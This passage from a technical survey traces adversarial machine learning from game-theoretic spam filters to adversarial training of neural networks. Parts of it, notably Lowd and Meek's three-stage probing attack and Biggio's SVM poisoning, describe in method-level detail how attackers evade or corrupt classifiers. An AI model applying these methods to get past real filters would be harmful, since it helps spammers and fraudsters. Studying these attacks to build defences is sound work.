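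The adversary's parameter $\rho_A$ had almost no effect on the F-measure on held-out mail but mattered much more on later mail. The researchers concluded that $\rho_A$ is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or separate knowledge about the spammers. The learner's parameter $\rho_L$ was easier to estimate, and the value chosen on held-out mail was close to the best one on all four collections. For $\rho_A$, they chose the values that generally did best on held-out mail over a wide range of $\rho_L$.

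More held-out mail might not solve the problem. To estimate what a change costs a spammer, one would want his original message, the altered version and the filter he was trying to pass, but a mail collection contains only the altered version. The two parameters can also partly substitute for each other, since a learner who expects large changes and one who regularizes strongly both end up with small weights.

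The 2011 Stackelberg experiments used even less information about the adversary. Brückner and Scheffer tuned the regularization parameters by cross-validation within each training sample, so the tuning mail came from the same period as the training mail.

### Learning about a filter by testing it

A spammer can open an account with the provider, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek developed a theory of this attack. The adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. He can submit any further message and learn only whether it passes. His goal is to find a passing message whose cost $a(x)$ is close to the minimum, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter. The number of tests he uses must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features.

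If the features are continuous and the filter is linear, he can do this in three stages:

1. Change the blocked message into the passing one, a feature at a time. The feature whose change flips the answer has a nonzero weight, and the direction of the flip gives its sign.
2. Adjust that feature until the message lies almost exactly on the boundary, then move it one unit further to the passing side.
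3. For each other feature, find how far it must move to get the message blocked again.

If the second feature has to move by 4 to undo a change of 1 in the first, its weight is a quarter as large. Once the adversary knows all the relative weights, he changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost per unit of change. Lowd and Meek prove that this brings his total cost as close to the minimum as he likes.

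When a word can only be present or absent, the same method fails, and even determining whether a word matters to the filter is NP-complete. If every change counts equally, the spammer can still get past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts from the legitimate message and undoes its differences from his spam one by one, as long as the result still passes. Then he tries to replace any two of the remaining changes with a single new one, and stops when no replacement works. If he still had more than twice the minimum, his two weakest changes together would lower the score less than the strongest change in the smallest set of changes that passes, so he could have replaced those two with that one.

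Lowd and Meek tested the word method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (logistic regression), trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. The simulated spammer did not know the features and guessed words from a dictionary or a shorter list. Each row of the table gives medians over 1,000 attacks, excluding those that failed to start.

| Words to try | Filter | Words changed | Test messages |
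|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common in the mail | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common in the mail | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

At least half of the attacks ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none ended more than 50% above it. But 16% of the attacks on naive Bayes and 28% of those on the maximum entropy model failed at the start, because swapping words in the body of the two initial emails never showed the effect of a single word. Lowd and Meek think a spammer could get around this by also changing the subject line or starting from another pair of emails.

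Ten thousand test messages are few for a spammer who sends millions, but an email provider might notice them or retrain the filter before the spammer finishes testing. Lowd and Meek left open how well their methods would work against a filter that changes often. They also did not try to limit the number of tests, and say that knowledge of email would reduce it considerably.

A spammer may be able to copy a filter without designing test messages. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, point out that anyone who can record a filter's decisions on ordinary mail has a labelled training set. If the provider could learn the filter efficiently from labelled mail, the spammer can too, and his task is easier because some classifier of the same type fits the filter's decisions perfectly. They copied naive Bayes filters and SVMs this way on Enron mail,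 the SVMs more accurately. Their theorem guarantees that the copy agrees with the filter on most ordinary mail, but padded spam is not ordinary mail, so the copy may mispredict the filter's decisions on the messages the spammer wants to send.

These results support the Stackelberg assumption for a filter that stays in place for a long time and the simultaneous game for one that changes within days. They also show that a spammer has a practical way to learn about the filter, while the provider has no comparable way to learn the spammer's costs, which it needs to compute either equilibrium.

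### When the opponent does not play the equilibrium

Unlike an equilibrium filter, a min-max filter has a guarantee that holds however irrational the opponent is, as long as he stays within the uncertainty set. A spammer who tests the filter before writing his mail already breaks the conditions that Brückner and Scheffer set for playing the Nash equilibrium.

In the one-email game with three equilibria, the third gives the provider a weight of 0.61 and a cost of 0.03. If the spammer removes the feature completely, the provider's cost rises to 0.71, although the spammer's own cost also rises, from 6.7 to 10.5. The model also lets the spammer make the feature negative, so the provider's possible cost has no upper limit. The Stackelberg filter has the same weakness, because the learner chooses it by predicting the adversary's lowest-cost reply. So does Dalvi and colleagues' adjusted filter,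 which can miss most of the spam if spammers stop disguising it.

Brückner and colleagues did test one simple departure from equilibrium, a sender who changes nothing. The unneeded defence hurt the performance of the Nash SVM less than that of Nash logistic regression. On the provider's mail, the Nash SVM beats the ordinary SVM on average if more than about 59% of the batches contain the attack, compared with 72% for Nash logistic regression. Without an attack, the Nash SVM lost at most 0.004 in F-measure on the other three collections, and it was slightly ahead on TREC 2007. But changing nothing and playing the equilibrium exactly are the two behaviours that the model describes most easily. The simulation did not include a spammer who works by trial and error, as Brückner and Scheffer say spammers do in practice.

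### From feature vectors to real emails and files

Every defence in the table except Dalvi and colleagues' lets the adversary choose feature values whether or not a working email could have them. Li and Vorobeychik studied how this assumption fails when the features omit information. Designers usually drop features that add little accuracy, to avoid overfitting. If a filter keeps "money" and drops "cash", the spammer can swap the words and the filter detects only that "money" is missing.

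One study trained naive Bayes, two kinds of SVM and a neural network on Enron mail with between 5 and 1,000 features, and attacked each one with an extended version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm. Without an attack, error was lowest at a moderate number of features. Under attack, it was lowest at a larger number, and when much of the mail was malicious, disguised messages that got past the filter could account for most of the errors. The usual method of choosing features by accuracy on unaltered mail therefore leaves a filter with too few features when it is attacked.

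Their simple remedy was to merge each group of interchangeable words into one feature. On Enron mail this often beat the Stackelberg filters with linear and logistic loss, but it did rather poorly on Ling-Spam. Their more elaborate remedy is a Stackelberg game against many adversaries, each with limits on how much he can test the filter and change his message. An adversary who finds no disguise within these limits sends his original message. The learner minimizes the hinge loss on the resulting mail plus a lasso penalty, which lets it keep more words when the adversaries are stronger.

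There is no formula for replies of this kind, so the solver keeps a list of attacks. It finds the best filter against the list, runs the attack algorithm on that filter, adds the new attacks and repeats, much as Teo and colleagues' solver collects worst-case transformations. To limit the work, Li and Vorobeychik replaced the individual spammers with about 100 typical ones. Their filter had lower error than the SVM and both Stackelberg filters in all the comparisons they report, including tests with budgets of only five queries and five changes. But their filter was trained against the same adversary used in the tests, while the Stackelberg filters were trained against a different one. The result shows that protection against squared-distance changes doesn't carry over well to word swaps, but it does not show that the new filter would work against real spammers. Two years later, *A General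 Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) gave the method's limit as 10 to 30 features.

Malware allows a clearer test than spam, because one can check whether an altered file still carries out its attack. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) compared attacks that change a detector's features directly with attacks that alter the actual malicious PDF files. Training on the feature attacks protected detectors that relied on a file's content from the real attacks, but gave only limited protection to detectors that relied on its structure. Protection improved in both cases when the model accounted for conserved features, which the attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. In spam, the link that the customer has to click is a rough equivalent.

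This partly vindicates the early models. An adversary who moves freely in the feature space can be a useful approximation of a real one, but whether he is depends on the features and can't be determined from the mathematics of the game. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) had already discussed how the limits on an adversary depend on the application.

### Uncertain costs

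A learner that can't estimate the adversary's costs can still represent its uncertainty about them. In a Bayesian game, a player assigns a probability to each thing the other player might want. The introduction's example, in which the provider and spammer had no equilibrium without randomizing, becomes a Bayesian game if the provider knows only that a quarter of spammers have the costs given there and that the cost of disguise is 4 higher for the rest.

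If the provider uses the narrow filter, the first group disguises its mail and the others send plain spam. The provider's average loss is $0.25\times6+0.75\times1=2.25$. The broad filter would give a loss of 2.5 against the same mail, so the provider has no reason to switch. No spammer has a reason to switch either, so this is an equilibrium, and it remains one as long as fewer than a third of the spammers belong to the first group.

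Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied the idea to predicting numbers. The learner has a prior distribution over the parameters of the adversary's goal, and the paper gives conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium. The researchers compared the resulting predictor with the Nash and min-max predictors and with ordinary linear regression. Two of them, Brückner and Scheffer, had earlier found that they could not estimate $\rho_A$.

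Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021) later returned to these games in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*. A variational inequality is the condition, used in the uniqueness argument for Nash games, that no player at an equilibrium gains by moving towards any other point.

A prior covers several possible adversaries instead of one, but the modeler needs some basis for choosing it. Held-out mail that hardly distinguishes one value of $\rho_A$ from another will do little to improve a prior over those values. The Bayesian regression game also models only one learner and one attacker, as *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* notes, whereas a spam campaign faces the filters of many providers at once.

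### Choosing a filter at random

Vorobeychik and Li, by contrast, accept that the adversary will learn the filter, but make what he learns less useful. The provider trains two filters and picks one at random for each message, the first with probability $p$. If the filters disagree on a fraction $\Delta$ of mail, an attacker who tries to copy this mixture with a single filter does best by copying the one used more often, and is wrong on a fraction $\Delta\min(p,1-p)$ of mail.

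If the attacker crafts one message to pass the first filter, it also passes the second with probability $1-\Delta$, so it succeeds with probability

$$p+(1-p)(1-\Delta).$$

If the attacker aims at the second filter, he succeeds with probability $1-p\Delta$. He will aim at whichever filter gives him the higher probability of success, and the provider minimizes that probability by choosing $p=\frac12$, whatever the accuracy of the two filters. The attack then succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$.

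Randomizing between two filters gains very little when both are good. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so if each has an error rate of 2%, they disagree on at most 4% of mail and the attack still succeeds at least 98% of the time. Using worse filters would raise $\Delta$, but Vorobeychik and Li do not recommend that. The calculation assumes that the attacker can't find a message that passes both filters. If he knows both well enough to find one, randomizing achieves nothing.

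Against indiscriminate attacks, which disturb a broad share of the mail instead of one chosen message, the provider should usually not randomize. If an attack causes errors on a fraction $f$ of the mail that a filter would have classified correctly, the filter's error rate rises from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+f(1-\varepsilon)$. With $f=0.3$, an error rate of 2% becomes 31.4% and one of 5% becomes 33.5%, and randomizing between the two filters gives a rate in between. Randomizing can help if the more accurate filter is much easier to attack. Vorobeychik and Li place spam nearer to indiscriminate attacks and targeted phishing nearer to attacks on one chosen message.

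Another experiment tested randomization on Enron mail by splitting the features into two halves and training a filter on each. With small training samples, the attacker's copy of the pair was much less accurate than his copy of a single filter. With larger samples the advantage faded, probably because the two filters classified most mail the same way.

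## Why the models were little used

These models seem to have been little used in deployed spam filters but used much more in research. Crossref, where publishers deposit the reference lists of their papers, lists 103 works that cite the 2011 Stackelberg paper. Mathematicians are still publishing faster solvers for one version of that game, and Hardt and colleagues applied the leader-follower idea to people who try to game decisions made about them.

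Evidence of a working deployment is harder to find. Brückner and Scheffer's group tested their filters on stored mail, and neither the 2011 nor the 2012 paper ends by mentioning a provider that used one. Both papers thank STRATO AG, a German web-hosting company, for its support, so at least one business was interested enough to help. The lack of a reported deployment is weak evidence that there was none, though. Brückner and colleagues note that email providers and credit-card companies don't fully document their security measures, so a provider could have trained a filter this way without telling anyone.

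The worst-case models received steadier attention in operations research, where robust optimization began. *Robust Classification*, published by the operations research society INFORMS, cites both Trafalis and Gilbert's robust SVM and the equivalence paper by Xu and colleagues. The work of Fertis, Bertsimas and Copenhaver belongs to the same line of research.

In a loose sense, anyone who trained a regularized SVM on overlapping classes also used one of these models, because Xu and colleagues proved that such training solves a min-max problem. But people set the penalty to avoid overfitting, and the resulting protection was usually far too small to hinder a spammer.

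### Training time and problem size

The papers that introduced the models acknowledged that training them took a lot of computation. Globerson and Roweis solved FDROP with CPLEX, a commercial optimizer, and put its practical limit at about 1,000 examples with 1,000 features. At that size, FDROP has about a million unknowns, compared with 2,000 for an ordinary SVM, which has one for each example and one for each feature.

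| Method | Training data | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| FDROP as a quadratic program (2006) | 50 emails, or 100 images of digits | Feasible up to about 1,000 examples and 1,000 features |
| Dekel and Shamir's linear program (2008) | MNIST digits | Needed a server with 16 GB of memory |
| FDROP with the bundle method (2007) | 4,000 emails with 206,908 word features | A few hundred rounds at most |
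| Nash games (2012) | 50 to 3,200 emails | Up to 150 times as long as ordinary training |
| Stackelberg games (2011) | 50 to 3,200 emails | Considerably more than ordinary training, least for the linear version |

The Nash solver that computes both players' best replies in every round could take 150 times as long as ordinary training. If ordinary training takes ten minutes, that solver could need 25 hours, too long for a provider that retrains every day. The other Nash solver was also slow, and Brückner and colleagues could not say which of the two was faster.

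The Nash game also scales badly, because the number of unknowns in the adversary's half is the square of the number of training emails. That half has 160,000 unknowns with 400 emails and about 10 million with 3,200. With all 169,612 emails in the provider's collection, it would have 29 billion, which would take some 230 GB to store. The logistic Stackelberg game is much smaller, because it needs only one extra number per email. But Brückner and Scheffer report that the gap in running time between the game models and ordinary training still widened as the training set grew.

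The computation needed for training probably explains the neglect of the Nash game at the scale of a large provider, at least with the solvers of 2012, but it doesn't explain the neglect of the other models. Teo and colleagues' bundle method removed FDROP's size limit only a year after Globerson and Roweis published FDROP. The linear Stackelberg game needed the least computation of the game models, and it amounts to an SVM with uneven margins, a method that had existed since 2003. Once trained, all of these models also run as fast as an ordinary linear classifier, provided they use no kernel. A Nash filter, for example, is a list of word weights like any other linear filter.

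The models were also harder to tune. Brückner and colleagues searched a grid of values for two parameters, where an ordinary filter has one. Trying ten values for each would take 100 training runs instead of 10, and each run was already slower. Recent mail was not enough to determine the best value of the extra parameter.

### A lead that shrinks as mail accumulates

The game models' accuracy advantage over ordinary filters was smallest on large training samples, where they needed the most computation. This weakened the case for using a slower method. The Nash filters' lead on the provider's mail narrowed as the training sample grew, and the 2011 paper reports the same for the Stackelberg filters, though the worst-case Stackelberg filter had no significant lead to begin with.

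The small samples were partly a choice. Globerson and Roweis trained their spam filters on 50 labelled emails but tuned them on 200. They said they wanted sparse problems in which most algorithms would overfit. Brückner and Scheffer drew 400 emails at a time from the 4,000 oldest in each collection. This was a sensible way to repeat the experiment 20 times, but someone building a single filter would have used all 4,000.

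A provider probably stays only briefly in the range of sample sizes where the games help. The provider's collection covers 1,061 days, or about 160 emails a day. If a quarter of them are legitimate, it takes five days to collect a balanced sample of 400 emails and about 40 days to collect one of 3,200. This is a small research collection, and a large webmail service receives as many emails in a moment. Labels are scarcer than emails, but users supply them whenever they press the spam button.

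The narrowing lead also raises doubt about what the games contributed. A game can improve a filter by regularizing it better, which helps most when examples are few, or by anticipating what spammers will do next. More training mail should shrink the first gain but have little effect on the second, since a larger archive doesn't make spammers change their messages any less. A lead that fades with sample size therefore looks more like the result of regularization. Alternatively, a large archive may hold so many variants of spam that an ordinary filter learns to spread its weight over many words and becomes somewhat robust without a game. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one a provider with plenty of data has less to gain from a game.

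The gains also depended on how much the test mail differed from the training mail. The game models had no significant advantage on TREC 2007, which covers only three months of mail. But when Teo and colleagues tested FDROP on other people's inboxes, it clearly outperformed the SVM even with 4,000 training emails.

The filters in these experiments were never retrained. Brückner and Scheffer trained theirs on the 4,000 oldest emails from the provider, which cover roughly the first 25 days if the mail arrived evenly, and then tested the unchanged filters on almost three years of later mail. On the mailing lists, the later mail covered about seven years. This is a fair way to measure how well a filter holds up over time, but nobody runs a filter this way. A provider would want to compare a Nash filter trained once with an ordinary filter retrained every week, and neither paper makes that comparison.

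Engineers usually chose a method by its score on recent held-out mail. Senders would have hardly changed their messages by then, so the test would have shown how much the defence lowered accuracy but missed most of the gain, which would only appear months later.

None of this applies when there are few training examples, as with a filter trained on one person's mailbox or a detector for a new kind of fraud. In published results, the game-theoretic models have their largest advantage in these settings, which would have made a better case for them than filtering mail for a whole provider.

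### What large operators did instead

When Pedro Domingos presented the work of Dalvi and colleagues in a 2004 seminar, he criticized the only existing remedy as "repeated, manual, ad hoc reconstruction of the classifier". Large operators later made this reconstruction quick and partly automatic, and gave their classifiers information that an opponent could not easily edit.

Three papers described systems in use at Google and Facebook. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) explained how Gmail scored the domains that mail came from, using user reports and its own filter's decisions. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) described how Google blocked harmful advertisements with a tiered system, in which classifiers handled some cases and human experts others. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) described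 real-time checks on everything users did on the site and emphasized responding fast when attackers changed their methods.

A reputation score changes the spammer's game because he can't edit a domain's record of sending wanted mail as he can edit the words of a message. He has to build a good record by behaving well, steal one, or start again with a new domain that has no record. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues similarly proposed choosing attributes by how well they work after the opponent has adapted. Following this principle doesn't require computing an equilibrium, only asking which signals are hard to fake.

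Fast retraining also weakens the case for predicting the opponent's reply. The models are meant to produce a filter that will survive the next round of changes, but if that round is a day away, the provider can wait and see what the spammers do. Brückner and colleagues allow for this, noting that a learner who can add each new attack to its training data is playing the same simultaneous game repeatedly.

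Retraining has its own weakness, because it lets opponents supply some of the training data. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* how an attacker could damage an SVM by inserting a single example. The attacker copies a real training example and flips its label. He then calculates how moving that example slightly would change the trained SVM, moves it in the direction that most increases the loss on a separate set of examples, and repeats. Their attacker knows the whole training set, which they admit is generally unrealistic, though he could use a similar sample instead. They note that defenders often collect malware from public repositories and honeypots (machines set up to attract attacks), where an attacker can leave whatever he likes.

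The prediction games assume that the adversary acts only after training, so they do not cover tampering with the training data. Operators who relied on retraining were exposed to such tampering, but they avoided most of the harm from attackers who changed their inputs after a model was trained, which is the problem the games address.

The claim that operators found other methods good enough is an inference. Taylor, Sculley and Stein and their colleagues explained what they had built but did not report trying and rejecting alternatives, and they may never have considered a Nash filter. The practical remedies were available by 2006, before most of the game-theoretic and robust-optimization models existed.

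### Attack research takes over

By 2012, researchers in computer security knew about the robust classifiers. Biggio and colleagues listed FDROP, the transformation method of Teo and colleagues, the 2009 Nash game and the work of Dekel and colleagues as existing responses to manipulated data. They also borrowed Globerson and Roweis's test on pairs of handwritten digits, but they used it to measure an attack, and much of the security literature moved toward measuring attacks.

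One of Biggio and colleagues' objections was that, with a nonlinear kernel, Brückner and Scheffer's adversary moves a point in the kernel's feature space, which a real attacker cannot access. A real attacker has to write an actual email. This mattered little to Brückner and Scheffer, who used the altered emails as a step in computing the weights and say outright that they are interested in the filter, not the transformed sample. Their 2012 paper does describe how to look for an input that matches a given point in the feature space, but only as something the adversary would have to do. Security researchers want to see the message because they otherwise can't tell whether the threat is real.

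Huang and colleagues organized their 2011 history of the field around types of attack, classified by what the attacker can influence and what he is trying to achieve. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2018), which traces the subject from the spam papers of 2004 to deep learning, discusses the games directly. Biggio and Roli call the approach promising but doubt that real attackers have the objectives that the games assign to them, and they worry that simulating enough attacks takes too much computation when data sets are large and have many features. These objections are the closest thing to a documented verdict from the field, and they match those that the experiments suggest. But they are the two researchers' own assessment, not the findings of a survey of why practitioners looked elsewhere.

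The models were not little used for lack of a pressing problem. In the 2000s, before researchers found that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network, spam and card fraud were already costing money, and the opponents were real people. If anything, the early models had a more pressing problem than most of machine learning.

A narrower version of the explanation is more convincing. In spam filtering, a worst-case classifier had to compete with the combination of blocking the sender, retraining overnight and asking users for feedback. When someone changes an image classifier's answer by altering a few pixel values, there is no sender to block, and retraining on ordinary new photographs doesn't obviously help. For image classifiers, researchers could state the worst case over a small set of changes exactly and measure it on a standard benchmark, and they had no easier remedy.

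## From robust optimization to adversarial training of neural networks

Each layer of a neural network takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The network's score is therefore not linear in the input, and no short formula gives the worst change to an image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that it is still easy to find changes that make a network misclassify an image, and that these changes can be too small for people to notice.

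They looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a network give image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$. To find it, they minimized

$$c\,|r|+\text{loss}(x+r,\,l)$$

with every pixel kept between 0 and 1, and adjusted $c$ to keep the change small. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. On the MNIST digits, an average distortion of about 0.06 was enough to bring a small network's accuracy down to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, still left about half the answers right. The altered images, which they called adversarial examples, often fooled other networks too. After they enlarged the distortion to 0.1, images made for one network fooled 43% of the time a network trained on entirely different digits. Random noise of that size fooled it 2.7% of the time.

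Szegedy and colleagues then trained a small MNIST network on data mixed with a pool of adversarial examples that they kept updating. Its test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with ordinary regularization and about 1.3% with dropout. They compared their method to hard-negative mining, a computer vision technique that retrains a model on the examples it gets wrong. They did not describe their method as a min-max problem.

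"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also tries to bound how much a small change to the input can alter a network's output. For a linear classifier, the dual norm of the weights gives the exact limit. For a network, multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change gives an upper bound. The paper's figures for the layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, multiply to about 790,000, leaving aside its normalization layers. This bound is too loose to show much about whether a small change can alter the network's answer.

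### From one gradient step to a min-max problem

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are nearly linear. A linear score adds up a small contribution from each pixel. If an image has 784 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.1, changing every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction moves the score by 19.6. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in a random direction typically moves it by about 0.7.

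They therefore treated the network's loss $L$ as linear near the image and moved every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

$$x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\bigr).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\nabla_xL$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. This is the fast gradient sign method. For logistic regression the step is exactly the worst change, and the training objective becomes the average of

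$$\ln\bigl(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)}\bigr),$$

which is the dual-norm formula of the robust SVMs with the logistic loss in place of the hinge loss. (The printed version multiplies the $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ term by the label as well, so the adversary would help the classifier on every example with label $-1$.) Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ stops mattering once the margin is large, whereas an ordinary penalty on the weights never does. Xu and colleagues' theorem had already drawn that line between a separate budget for each example and a shared one.

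For deeper networks they minimized the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on the altered one. On MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.25$, this cut the error on gradient-sign images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two control networks trained with random pixel noise of the same size still had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on average damage thus gave almost no protection against chosen damage in this experiment, which bears on van der Maaten and colleagues' advice to prepare for average damage.

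Two groups wrote down the full min-max problem in 2015:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\delta_i\in U_i}\ L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, reached the min-max problem from Goodfellow's paper. (They are not the Huang, Joseph and colleagues who wrote the 2011 history of the field.) They defined the dual norm from scratch, used it to find the worst change to the input under a linear approximation of the network, and proved that the min-max problem is convex for logistic regression. The extra loss that the adversary causes is not convex by itself. With one example, $x=1$ with label $+1$, and $\varepsilon=0.5$, it rises from 0.16 at a weight of 1 to 0.19 at a weight of 2, then falls to 0.07 at a weight of 5.

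They also tried letting the adversary change the output of a middle layer instead of the image. On MNIST, the network trained this way got 64.6% of images right under their strongest attack, compared with 86.2% for the network trained on altered images. A small change to the image caused a much larger change in the middle layer than the training had allowed for. Biggio and colleagues had made a similar objection to models in which the adversary moves points in a kernel's feature space.

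In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) approached the problem through robust optimization. They called $U_i$ an uncertainty set, described the equivalence between robust and regularized SVMs, and showed that Goodfellow's method is close to a special case of their own. Because finding the exact worst image is intractable, they took one step on each image to increase the loss and then one step on the weights to decrease it, which roughly doubles the training time. On MNIST, accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 99.09% to 99.33%. On a fixed set of altered images that the original network always misclassified, accuracy rose to 80%.

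They tested fresh attacks using only single gradient steps and reported about 70% accuracy with $\varepsilon=0.7$. This cannot be true robustness, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image plain grey. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this objection and replaced the single step with a longer search.

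### Projected gradient training

Mądry and colleagues allow each pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$. Their training repeats these steps:

1. Take a small batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within its allowed range.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and move every pixel a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has left its range, put it back on the edge. This is the projection in "projected gradient".
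4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Treat the resulting images as ordinary training examples with their original labels, and move the weights one step downhill on the loss.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, with $\varepsilon=8$ and steps of 2. If it starts at 103 and the slope is always positive, it moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which is reset to 108, the maximum allowed, and it stays there. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 40 steps for MNIST. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training takes roughly 8 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 41 times as long on MNIST.

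The search could still stop at a poor local maximum. To check for this, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, and none was much higher than the rest. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find a much higher loss. They acknowledged that this does not rule out isolated points with higher loss that such a search never reaches.

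Their largest CIFAR-10 network shows why the quality of the search matters. The table gives its accuracy after three kinds of training.

| Training images | Unaltered test images | One gradient-sign step | 20 projected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by one gradient-sign step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by seven projected steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

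The network trained on single-step attacks classified images attacked this way more accurately than unaltered ones, because it had learned to recognize the narrow set of changes that a single step produces. It classified no images correctly when they were attacked with a stronger search. The earlier linear models could not fail in this way because their solvers were exact.

Even the last row gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. The same network scored 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one. On MNIST, more steps and restarts lowered the accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. Some small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the projected attack gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training produced an accurate classifier.

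### Danskin's theorem

Step 5 needs a justification, because the altered image depends on the weights, and moving the weights changes which image is worst. Mądry and colleagues rely on a theorem that Danskin published in 1967. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the loss after the worst change in a closed and bounded set $S$. If the loss is differentiable in the weights and its slopes vary continuously, then moving the weights in direction $h$ changes $\phi$ at the rate

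$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\ \text{worst at}\ \theta}\ h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

If there is only one worst change, the slope of $\phi$ equals the slope of the ordinary loss at that change. For example, with one feature $x=2$, label $+1$, weight $w=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the worst input is 1.5. The hinge loss there is $1-1.5w$, which has slope $-1.5$. The worst-case loss, $1-2w+0.5w$, has the same slope.

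The theorem explains why this learner need not predict how the adversary will react. In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game, a new filter changes the adversary's reply, which in turn changes the learner's loss. When the adversary maximizes the learner's own loss, a small change in his reply has no first-order effect on that loss, because the reply already maximizes it. Goodfellow and colleagues tried attacks that let the learner take the adversary's reaction into account, and found that the regularizing effect was weaker.

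Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Most use the function $\max(0,z)$, known as a ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training practically never lands exactly on a corner. A more serious problem is that the search returns a local maximum, and, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes, the theorem then does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues respond by applying the theorem to a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point. A step then reduces the loss within that region, but the loss elsewhere in $S$ may rise.

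A search can also stop at a flat point where the learner's gradient is zero. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in an appendix. The function $\theta z^2$, with $z$ between 0 and 1 and $\theta=1$, behaves this way. The worst choice is $z=1$, but the slope in $z$ is zero at $z=0$, so a search can stop there. The gradient in $\theta$ is also zero at $z=0$, so training on that point does not lower $\theta$.

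### A wrong corollary

Mądry and colleagues also drew the corollary that moving against the gradient at any worst change to the input lowers the worst-case loss, even if there are several worst changes. Latorre and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Mądry and colleagues had proved that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and concluded that moving the opposite way lowers it, but the maximum of several functions can rise in both directions.

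Training on a worst-case input can increase the worst-case loss, even for a linear classifier. Consider a classifier with weights $(0.5,0)$ and no offset, and one example $(1,0)$ with label $+1$. If the adversary can change each feature by up to 0.8, the worst-case hinge loss is 0.9. The adversary reaches it by lowering the first feature to 0.2. The second feature has no weight, so its value does not affect the loss, and the search may return $(0.2,\,0.8)$. A training step of size 0.1 on that input changes the weights to $(0.52,\,0.08)$. The adversary can then set the second feature to $-0.8$, and the worst-case loss is now 0.96. Any positive step size would increase it.

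The remedy is to use several worst inputs at once. Averaging $(0.2,\,0.8)$ with $(0.2,\,-0.8)$ gives $(0.2,\,0)$, and a step on this input changes only the first weight, which lowers the loss to 0.896. Danskin's Descent Direction, a method by Latorre and colleagues, finds the best weighted combination of the gradients at a finite set of adversarial examples. An appendix to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to language processing, explains that reducing a model's sensitivity to one adversarial example may leave it more sensitive to others.

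The flaw does little harm when the loss is convex in the weights. In this case, the version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) shows that the gradient at any worst change is a subgradient, the slope of a flat surface that touches the worst-case loss from below. A small step against a subgradient can raise the loss but still brings the weights closer to the best ones. In the example, weights of $(5,0)$ have zero worst-case loss, and the bad step shortens the distance to them from 4.50 to 4.48. Repeated steps of shrinking size therefore solve the early linear models, but this guarantee does not hold for neural networks.

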